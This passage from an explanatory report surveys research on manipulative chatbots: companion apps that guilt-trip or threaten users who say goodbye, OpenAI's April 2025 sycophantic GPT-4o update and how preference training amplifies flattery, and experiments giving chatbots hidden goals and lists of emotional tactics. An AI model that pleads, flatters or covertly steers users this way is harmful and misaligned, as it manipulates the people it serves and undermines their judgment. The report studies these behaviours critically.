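After the conversation, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether a reply raised a particular feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also did more afterwards.

Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect on all three measures. After the plea, however, curiosity was associated with doing less, perhaps because people found Jessie needy. Anger explained part of the extra messages and words for all five tactics but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people typed a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor the expectation of enjoying more conversation explained any of the effects.

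Researchers in this field usually cite reactance as a reason why pressure fails. Here it increased engagement, because a person who writes "You can't stop me" has sent another message, and a company that measures only engagement would count that as a success.

The finding about guilt deserves some caution. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so a quarrel with Jessie could have caused their anger or resulted from it. They may also have been reluctant to admit feeling remorse about leaving a computer program or wanting to apologise to it, as Nass's participants were to admit being polite to a computer.

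The replies to Jessie suggest that many of her participants were polite too. The researchers read a sample of about 50 conversations for each tactic, all from people who had written at least one more message. About 43 percent of these people answered politely, 31 percent were curious, 15 percent objected, and 75 percent repeated that they were leaving. Many did more than one of these. Politeness was most common after premature exit and the plea, at a little over half. One participant comforted Jessie through several rounds of pleading and told her, "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight o'clock. Others were less gentle, and one told Jessie, with a "lol", that she was about to stop existing.

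People often apologise to strangers who bump into them, without feeling that they did anything wrong. Jessie's participants may have reassured her out of the same politeness. If so, a guilt-laden reply can keep people chatting for a few moments even when it doesn't make them feel guilty. But the percentages exclude everyone who pressed the button without writing anything more, so only some of the participants stayed out of politeness.

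In June 2025, De Freitas and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 1,160 people chosen to resemble the American population. Half talked to the companion for five minutes before saying goodbye and half for fifteen. The hint worked equally well on both groups. It made people 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale, but no keener on the conversation.

Attachment may still matter despite this result. The difference was ten minutes of contact between strangers, and the researchers tested only the hint, which works without attachment. A plea for company would have been a better test, because people are more likely to feel guilty towards someone they are close to.

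### Which replies people hold against the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from an invented company, Companiona. They read a user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Their wish to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after emotional pressure to respond, 70 after the plea, and 74 after the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. The averages for premature exit (48) and the hint (43) did not differ clearly from the neutral reply's.

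The plea and the arm-grabbing also made people more inclined to hold the company legally liable. Both averaged about 76, compared with 58 for the neutral reply. The 58 is oddly high for "Okay. That's all for now." People may believe that companies should be responsible for whatever their chatbots write, in which case only the differences between the scores are very informative. Support for suing the company was much lower, at 17 after the neutral reply, 31 after the plea and 37 after the arm-grabbing.

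Participants recognised all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They apparently didn't mind the hint, although it had kept people longest in the earlier experiment. The plea had the smallest effect on behaviour and was among the most resented. A company that tested its replies as Duolingo tests its reminders would presumably keep the hints and drop the pleas.

The audit suggests that companion app companies had not done this. Premature exit and the plea were the most common tactics on the apps but the two weakest in the experiment, and hints made up only 16 percent of the manipulative replies. This pattern looks more like a language model imitating clingy lovers in romantic fiction than a product someone tuned to hold users. That inference is weak, because the experiment used a single wording for each tactic, and a company may care more about whether users return the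 next day than about keeping them in the chat a little longer. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training or from both.

Participants in this experiment reacted to an imaginary app, but there had been some real reactions after the earlier experiment with Jessie. One participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, and others who had taken part joined in. They called her "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one said she reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if the relationship ended.

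### Users with a longer attachment

Real users of companion apps have far more reason to feel guilty about leaving than Jessie's participants, who were paid, met her once, and said goodbye when a pop-up prompted them to. Real users may know their companion for years. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier study by De Freitas, which found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

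For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 such people, who had all been 18 to 25 during the relationship. Most also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything" and wonder whether to keep the app. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

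Other companions asked for reassurance long before any goodbye. One woman told hers every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it or was only using him. She came to think that he might need company more than she did, since he could feel alive only while they talked. A student told his companion that he was tired of studying. She replied that this made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved, and he stopped discussing his studies to ask about her worry.

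The most extreme case involved a character on Character.AI that another user had modelled on a mentally ill man in a novel. The woman dating him hadn't read the book. He insulted her, told her what to wear to a party, and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with him. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

These accounts describe the sense of responsibility that the experiment failed to detect, but they can't show how common it is. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on social media, some of them because they had posted publicly about their companions, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. The pressure also didn't always work. The suicide threat distressed the woman but didn't save the relationship.

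### Further examinations of companion apps

In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin and elsewhere, got similar replies from a partly different set of apps. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), they told companions on Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and wrote that it would miss them deeply. Linky's and Replika's expressed concern and asked why. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but then walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression.

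This is one message per app, so it shows that such replies occur but not how often. Companies also routinely ask customers why they are cancelling, usually with a form. Rauh and colleagues point out that the question is different here because the characters had claimed a bond with the user almost from the first message, which gave them a pretext for acting hurt.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) goes beyond single replies by having simulated users with set personalities hold longer conversations with Replika. A language model labels the companion's strategies and any harm. Researchers could use the same method to compare how a companion responds to a goodbye on the first day and after a month.

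The broadest survey of these apps, *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026), looked mostly at their screens and features. It found 489 apps that advertise AI companionship in Apple's and Google's stores. In December 2025, one of the researchers tried 30 of them: the ten most reviewed, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remainder.

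Two of the 30 apps, neither among the ten most reviewed, showed the user a plea to stay. It appeared in a pop-up when the researcher tried to leave the chat screen, was written in the companion's voice, and suggested that leaving would be "cruel". Replika responded more mildly when the researcher deleted the account, showing the companion with crossed arms above the words "Is this the end?"

Two in 30 is much lower than 37 percent, but the figures measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues typed a goodbye and read the companion's answer, while Brigham and colleagues counted what the interface did when someone tried to leave. An app that showed no pleading window could still have a companion that pleaded in the chat.

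The windows that open when users try to leave the chat are better evidence of intent than a chatbot's replies, because someone had to decide to add them and to present their message as the companion's. They are close to confirmshaming, since they interrupt users who are leaving and make them feel unkind for going.

Some of the 30 apps also rewarded people for staying. Twelve had levels, some of which rose as the user interacted with the companion, and three gave users in-app currency for time spent, such as one gem for every five minutes. Brigham and colleagues call these features *potential* dark patterns, because trying out an app doesn't show how it affects its users.

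### Why a test of general assistants left shaming out

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took a different view of shaming in *DarkBench*, a test for dark patterns in general-purpose language models. They left out confirmshaming because it was difficult to measure and because, they wrote, chatbots "rarely use emotional manipulation" of that kind.

DarkBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of 660 prompts for comparing models, designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Kran and colleagues sent the prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and had three of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judge all the answers.

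| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or otherwise harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Answering as if the chatbot were a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
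| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% |

The average across all categories was 48 percent. User retention, the category closest to farewell tactics, appeared in 97 percent of answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B and 41 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Those rates describe answers to people who had asked for a friend. In one prompt, the user wants someone nice to talk to every day and says the chatbot seems friendly. Llama 3 70B agreed enthusiastically, while Claude 3 Opus thanked the user but said it couldn't commit to daily talks. Someone who prefers Claude's answer could still reasonably think that Llama's has little in common with begging a user not to leave.

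The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The published averages are identical to GPT-4o's ratings. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the overall average falls from 48 to 32 percent and user retention from 77 to 49 percent. Kran and colleagues found that the judges mostly ranked the models similarly, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released several generations, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

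DarkBench couldn't have detected farewell tactics because each test consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the user had no conversation to leave. Kran and colleagues also acknowledged that confirmshaming might be common in models designed to sell subscriptions. Their remark that it is rare may have been fair for the assistants they tested, and the audit of companion apps doesn't contradict it.

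However, the division between assistants and companions is not firm. The student had used ChatGPT to create the girlfriend who worried that he would stop talking to her. The same kind of model can give plain answers as an assistant and pleading ones as a girlfriend, so testing it as an assistant may reveal little about how it behaves in the roles that users or companies give it.

### What companions do for lonely people

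Many people use AI companions because they would otherwise have no one to talk to. Sara Megan Kay, who regards a Replika character as her husband, told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid" (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). She says most people who choose AI companionship know exactly what they are getting into.

The earlier study led by De Freitas found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. Participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes a day over a week. The relief was about as great as from talking to another person and greater than from watching YouTube videos, according to a summary in the blog post *AI Companions Are Filling a Real Void* (Peak of Trending, 2026). *Cruel Companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) accuses the industry of exploiting loneliness but also accepts that companions may offer cheap and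 accessible emotional support.

Results over longer periods and with heavier use are less encouraging. Brigham and colleagues cite a randomised study of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. In one analysis of posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, about 25 percent reported a net benefit and 3 percent described harm, but people harmed by a companion are unlikely to stay on such a forum.

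The favourable evidence supports companions but doesn't justify their farewell tactics. If people feel better because a companion listens to them, they would still have that benefit after a polite goodbye. One could argue that some users want a companion who is sorry to see them go, and that a cold goodbye would spoil the relationship they came for. That is a fair defence of "You're leaving already?", which put off hardly anyone in the experiment with Companiona, but a poor defence of the plea, which made people want to quit the app.

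Flourish's companion did without the tactics. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so the true rate is very probably below 2 percent. But Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people online. Its record doesn't prove that an app funded by advertising could afford to do the same. Chai is better evidence because it showed advertisements and sold extras, as PolyBuzz did, yet its companions used farewell tactics less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz's.

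## How ChatGPT came to flatter its users, and what flattery does to them

Most people enjoy praise, so it is less likely to annoy users than a companion app's pleas for them to stay. That enjoyment helped an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT pass OpenAI's tests in April 2025 and reach hundreds of millions of people.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs what happened, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from a version known inside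 the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

OpenAI also had a Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone. Its members tried HH and thought it seemed off because it prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in extravagant terms. OpenAI released it anyway, and the rollout finished on Friday 25 April.

Users started complaining immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". More seriously, the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI counted both compliments and approval, such as telling an angry user that the anger is justified, as sycophancy.

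Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring a version from late March, a process that took about a day. That version also flattered users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that had come with it.

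OpenAI explained the failure twice. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have made the sycophancy worse for some users. The company called this an early assessment.

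None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The A/B test couldn't fill the gap because, like the training, it relied on whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. The warning came from staff who judged the answers by another standard. OpenAI went with the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

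OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence against a model is its testers' impressions. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, goes further and considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the buttons are informative because a thumbs-down usually means an answer has failed. But keeping only the thumbs-down wouldn't solve the problem, because people can also use it on answers that are true but unwelcome.

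### How training can produce praise that nobody ordered

In *preference training*, a language model writes several answers to a prompt. Developers score the answers with one or more reward signals, which come from people's ratings or a model of those ratings, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model already flatters users now and then, and raters like those answers a little better, flattery will become more common without anyone at OpenAI having to write a compliment or ask for one.

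The mathematics of the textbook version shows how far it can spread. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the odds that A beats B are e^(*r*_A − *r*_B). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess federations rate players with a closely related one.

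If developers simply trained for the highest score, the model might end up writing strange text that happens to exploit errors in the scoring. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and train for the highest value of

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the various answers have changed. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. For a choice between a flattering answer and a plain one, this means

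new odds of flattery = old odds × (odds that raters prefer flattery)^(1/β)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model flatters users in 10 percent of its answers and that raters prefer the flattering answer to the plain one 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 6.4 to 1, so the trained model flatters users in about 86 percent of its answers.

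In this example, plain answers almost disappear after training, even though raters chose them 40 percent of the time. Training amplifies the majority's preference instead of reproducing the raters' split. The strength of the penalty, β, determines by how much. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, the same raters would raise the habit only from 10 to 14 percent.

The same arithmetic shows how a new reward signal could undo the effect of an old one, as OpenAI suspects. Suppose a second signal, which rewards accuracy, lowers a flattering answer's score by exactly as much as users' approval raises it. The two cancel out, and flattery stays at 10 percent. If developers then halve the weight of the accuracy signal to make room for other signals, flattery rises to about 46 percent without anyone intending it.

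OpenAI's actual training is more complicated than this example. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, real training stops short of the ideal solution, and OpenAI hasn't published how it weights its signals. The example therefore shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Users may also reward flattery more than hired raters do, because they are the ones being complimented, whereas a stranger reading the exchange about the cereal café would probably not have been charmed.

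Duolingo's software also learned from users' reactions which reminders worked, but it chose among texts that staff had written. A company that trains a chatbot on users' reactions may not know what behavior it has selected until people complain.

### From severe cases to ordinary quarrels

Some ChatGPT users came to serious harm during the spring and summer of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to the chatbot, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It told a mother in Maine that she could speak to spirits, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. These cases don't show how often a validating chatbot causes a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or 560,000 people, showed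 possible signs of psychosis or mania, but among so many users, some would show such signs whatever the chatbot wrote.

Cheng and colleagues looked for milder effects in the general population. They measured *social sycophancy*, which means approval of the user's actions, views or self-image, whereas earlier research had mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement of fact. A chatbot can flatter users in this way even while contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

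The researchers gave three collections of texts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Among the answers that took a clear position, they measured what share approved of what the user had done or planned. The first collection contained 3,027 requests for general advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved of 47 percent.

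The paper's main finding is that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, which probably means 49 percentage points. On the general advice questions, people approved 39 percent of the time, and a chart gives the models' lead as a difference of 48, which would put them at about 87 percent. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, and individual members of the forum may well have sided with some of the posters.

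### Being right and making amends

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being on one side of a dispute from the Reddit forum, without knowing that its members had judged that side wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

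The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 higher (62%) | 1.45 lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 higher (43%) | 1.03 lower (21%) |
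| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 1.04 higher (25%) | 0.49 lower (10%) |

Participants' messages to the other person showed a similar difference. Half apologised or admitted fault after an endorsement, compared with three-quarters after criticism. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

The effects were smallest in the live conversations, presumably because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrel with someone they know than about a stranger's quarrel they have just read about. But half a point on a seven-point scale is a substantial change from one short conversation.

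People rated the answers of the model that endorsed them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". When the researchers told them a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Labeling a chatbot as an AI is therefore unlikely to protect users from flattery.

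A warm, human-like tone didn't change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Compliments and agreement also had separate effects in Sun and Wang's experiment. A company could make a chatbot as friendly as it liked without causing this harm, as long as the chatbot didn't endorse whatever the user had done.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. Criticism may account for a good part of it, since disapproval changed behaviour more than praise did in Midden and Ham's washing-machine experiments. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been in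 the right, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled them. The researchers asked about intentions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

Companies still face a problem, whichever reply caused most of the difference. People preferred the reply that left them surer of themselves and less ready to apologise, and a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will give them more replies like it.

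### A chatbot with instructions not to flatter

One apparent remedy is to tell the chatbot not to flatter users. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027; released September 2026) tested this in a trial of career counselling. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their career plans, either by answering survey questions or by talking to a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The trial ran twice, first with students and then with a national sample. In the second run, the researchers instructed the chatbot not to be overly agreeable or "automatically validate everything the user says", and to ask gently challenging questions.

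The researchers used language models to classify all 17,930 turns of the conversations, after checking the models' labels against those of two human coders. In the national sample, the chatbot praised, approved or reassured in 51.7 percent of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. It raised a doubt or counterargument in 1.2 percent, and more than half of the participants got none in four days. After participants took a position, the chatbot affirmed them 42 times as often as it challenged them.

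The praise also depended little on what people wrote. It followed 48 to 57 percent of messages in which they explored options, described a problem, revised a plan or typed only a few words, and 67 percent of those in which they committed to something. Most of it was therefore not contingent praise, and resembled the random compliments in the 1997 guessing game, except that these participants hadn't been told the compliments were random. Two-thirds of those who described how the study had affected their view of themselves reported no change, and many of them felt it had confirmed what they already believed.

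The instruction may have had some effect. In the first run, which had only a milder warning against overdoing positive feedback, the chatbot gave praise in 84 percent of its turns. The drop to 52 percent could come from the firmer wording or from the different participants. The request for challenging questions seems to have had no effect, since their rate was about 1 percent with or without it. The chatbot did much better with a limit of two sentences per reply, which it met 72 percent of the time. Nepal and colleagues therefore suggest replacing vague rules about manner with rules a developer can check by counting, such as at most one approving phrase per reply.

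Participants who talked to the chatbot finished slightly less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful about them, than those who filled in the survey. Flattery doesn't seem to be the reason. The share of turns containing praise ranged from 24 to 73 percent between participants, and those who got the most did no worse than those who got the least. Heavily praised participants had more doubts afterwards, but they had also been more doubtful at the start. Later doubt was instead associated with the chatbot asking participants to make a decision, especially because it usually asked again when they hesitated. In 45 percent of these requests, it also praised an option.

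This result needn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. Telling someone that becoming a nurse is a solid plan does less harm than telling him that he was right to insult his sister. Nepal and colleagues also had no way to judge whether a participant's plan was bad. Everyone in their study received a lot of praise, so they couldn't compare praise with no praise. They had complete results from 107 people, so they could have missed a small effect.

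### What developers now require

OpenAI had a rule against flattery before it released the April update. Under its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, a user who asks for an opinion on their work should get a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on this passage when OpenAI revised the document in February 2025. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, uses the April update as an example of a product that did not behave as its developer had promised.

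The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the rule and illustrated it with good and bad answers. In one example, a user asks about a definition of the electoral college that they say seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labels as sycophantic an answer that calls the definition great and says it needs no changes. That answer contradicts the user, so OpenAI evidently doesn't equate sycophancy with agreement. In another example, a user shares a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The bad answer praises the poem without mentioning that it lacks the traditional syllable pattern. The good answer mentions the pattern but still calls the poem "unique and evocative", which some readers would consider generous. The rule permits plenty of praise as long as the user also gets useful criticism.

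The current version, dated 18 August 2026, clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which list no change to the rule on flattery. In October 2025, OpenAI had added a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A model update in March 2026 reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. Such teasers appeal to curiosity, like the companion's hint in the farewell experiment that it had one more thing to say.

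Anthropic has similar requirements for its Claude models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is useful to them and not out of compulsion. This goes further than a rule about honest feedback, since even accurate praise could be used to keep someone online.

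Recent measurements suggest that models follow such rules more often than they used to, but not reliably. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that cover the whole document. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Flattery is a small part of the document, and another OpenAI model did the grading. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't reflect how often each situation arises in real use.

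Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude held its position under pressure and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations, according to a passage from the company that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 38 percent in conversations about spirituality and 25 percent in those about relationships, the subject on which Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement makes people less willing to repair a quarrel.

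These percentages don't show whether Claude flatters less than the models Cheng and colleagues tested, because the studies measured different things. Cheng's team counted any clear approval of the user's actions, Anthropic looked for a failure to be frank, and DarkBench's definition of sycophancy was different from both. The models have also changed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so both the experiments on quarrels and the career study describe a generation of chatbots that most people no longer use.

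### Whether unplanned flattery is a tactic

The April update wasn't a tactic in the usual sense, because nobody was using the flattery to achieve something. OpenAI's own rules forbade what the model did, and the company withdrew the update within days and was embarrassed by the affair. The model had no aim of its own either. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbade the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, by psychological manipulation or otherwise, but a chatbot that praises every business plan isn't steering anyone towards a particular one. Calling the update a tactic would put it in the same category as Amazon's decline link, which someone wrote deliberately, and would obscure a difference in intent that matters when assigning blame.

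The case for the opposite answer rests on how OpenAI selected the model. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, and the HH version stood out partly because it brought people back. OpenAI's staff didn't write the flattery, but managers chose the version that contained it, partly because of its effect on users. Brignull warned that the same thing can happen with web pages, and Joshi and colleagues would count the flattery as a dark pattern regardless of intent.

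Accounts differ on what the managers knew. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some found the model slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The release was a careless mistake if OpenAI is right, but if the employees are right, the company knew the model flattered users and released it for the sake of its popularity. That would be close to using flattery as a tactic, even if nobody had designed it as one.

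OpenAI has known since May 2025 that flattery can win an A/B test and that it can't be detected from users' approval, so the company can no longer plead ignorance. GPT-5, which became the default that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. If OpenAI had met that goal by making ChatGPT endorse people more, the flattery would have been a tactic by either definition.

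There is no evidence that it did so. OpenAI let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". According to its release notes, an update in January 2026 made the default model more conversational, and one in February made it more measured. Users who pick the friendly setting are asking for warmth, much as some learners ask for strict reminders, but few are asking the chatbot to take their side in every quarrel. They would have trouble noticing if it did, since the participants in Cheng's experiments mistook endorsement for objectivity.

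## Chatbots given a hidden goal and a list of emotional tactics

GPT-4o flattered its users without anyone at OpenAI telling it to, but a company that builds a product on a language model could give that instruction deliberately. The company writes the system prompt, which its customers never see, so it can give the chatbot a goal that users don't share, such as selling them a more expensive product, and a list of emotional tactics for achieving it. Unlike a shaming button, which shows every visitor the same words, a chatbot can fit its praise or reproach to what the user has just typed.

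### Six chatbots and three families of tactics

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this design on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or how to deal with loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

Some participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it, collecting personal data or encouraging spending. Others talked to one with a hidden goal that served the user, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. A third group talked to a neutral chatbot that only gave the pros and cons. Each type of chatbot had a general version and a version personalised using a questionnaire about the user's personality, moral values and aims in life, so there were six conditions.

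The four chatbots with hidden goals also had a list of tactics, which the researchers sorted into three families.

| Family | Tactics include | Invented example, for someone unsure about investing |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Guilt, shame, flattery, fear, anger, hope, pity | "You've obviously thought harder about this than most people do." |
| Attention | Making one option the default, scarcity, asking for a small commitment first | "You could put in twenty dollars and see how it feels." |
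| Social norms | Popularity, experts, group loyalty, fear of being left behind | "Most of your colleagues have probably started already." |

Before each reply, the software drew one tactic at random from each of three families, and the model could use one of them or none. The software kept a record so that it would vary its choices. Guilt, shame and flattery together came up in fewer than half of the draws, so this chatbot could not flatter or scold in every reply.

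Before and after the conversation, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much they agreed with a statement related to the hidden goal. People who asked about investing, for example, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

The ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but the hidden goals did not cause all of that movement. The average includes the neutral chatbots and counts movement in either direction, and some people would have placed the slider differently the second time even without a conversation. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief, which is a better measure of its effect. If 30 percent would have moved that way otherwise, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46 percent.

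The experiment can't show how much the tactics contributed, because every chatbot with a hidden goal was also given the list. Shen and colleagues don't give separate results for guilt, shame or flattery either. Those results might not have been very reliable, since two trained readers who labelled a sample of the chatbot's turns agreed on the tactic only 55 percent of the time.

### Predicting whom a chatbot will move

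Scanning conversations for manipulative language may do little to protect users. Shen and colleagues tried four earlier methods of detecting manipulation, deceit or persuasion, and found that the scores were barely related to how far people's beliefs moved. The best method, a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change.

They then gave four language models the conversation and the user's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and its predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people's ratings changed. Information about the user's personality and background made little difference.

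These correlations are less useful than they sound. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, while predicting no change for everyone would have been off by 15.7. The other three models were off by 15.6 to 16.6 points, about the same as predicting no change or slightly worse. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating alone, because a person who starts at 95 can hardly move up. An auditor with the transcripts would therefore have a poor idea of which users the chatbot had influenced.

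### Whether the list adds anything

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared a chatbot that had only a hidden goal with one that also had a list of emotional tactics. Some of the 233 participants considered imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered imaginary emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

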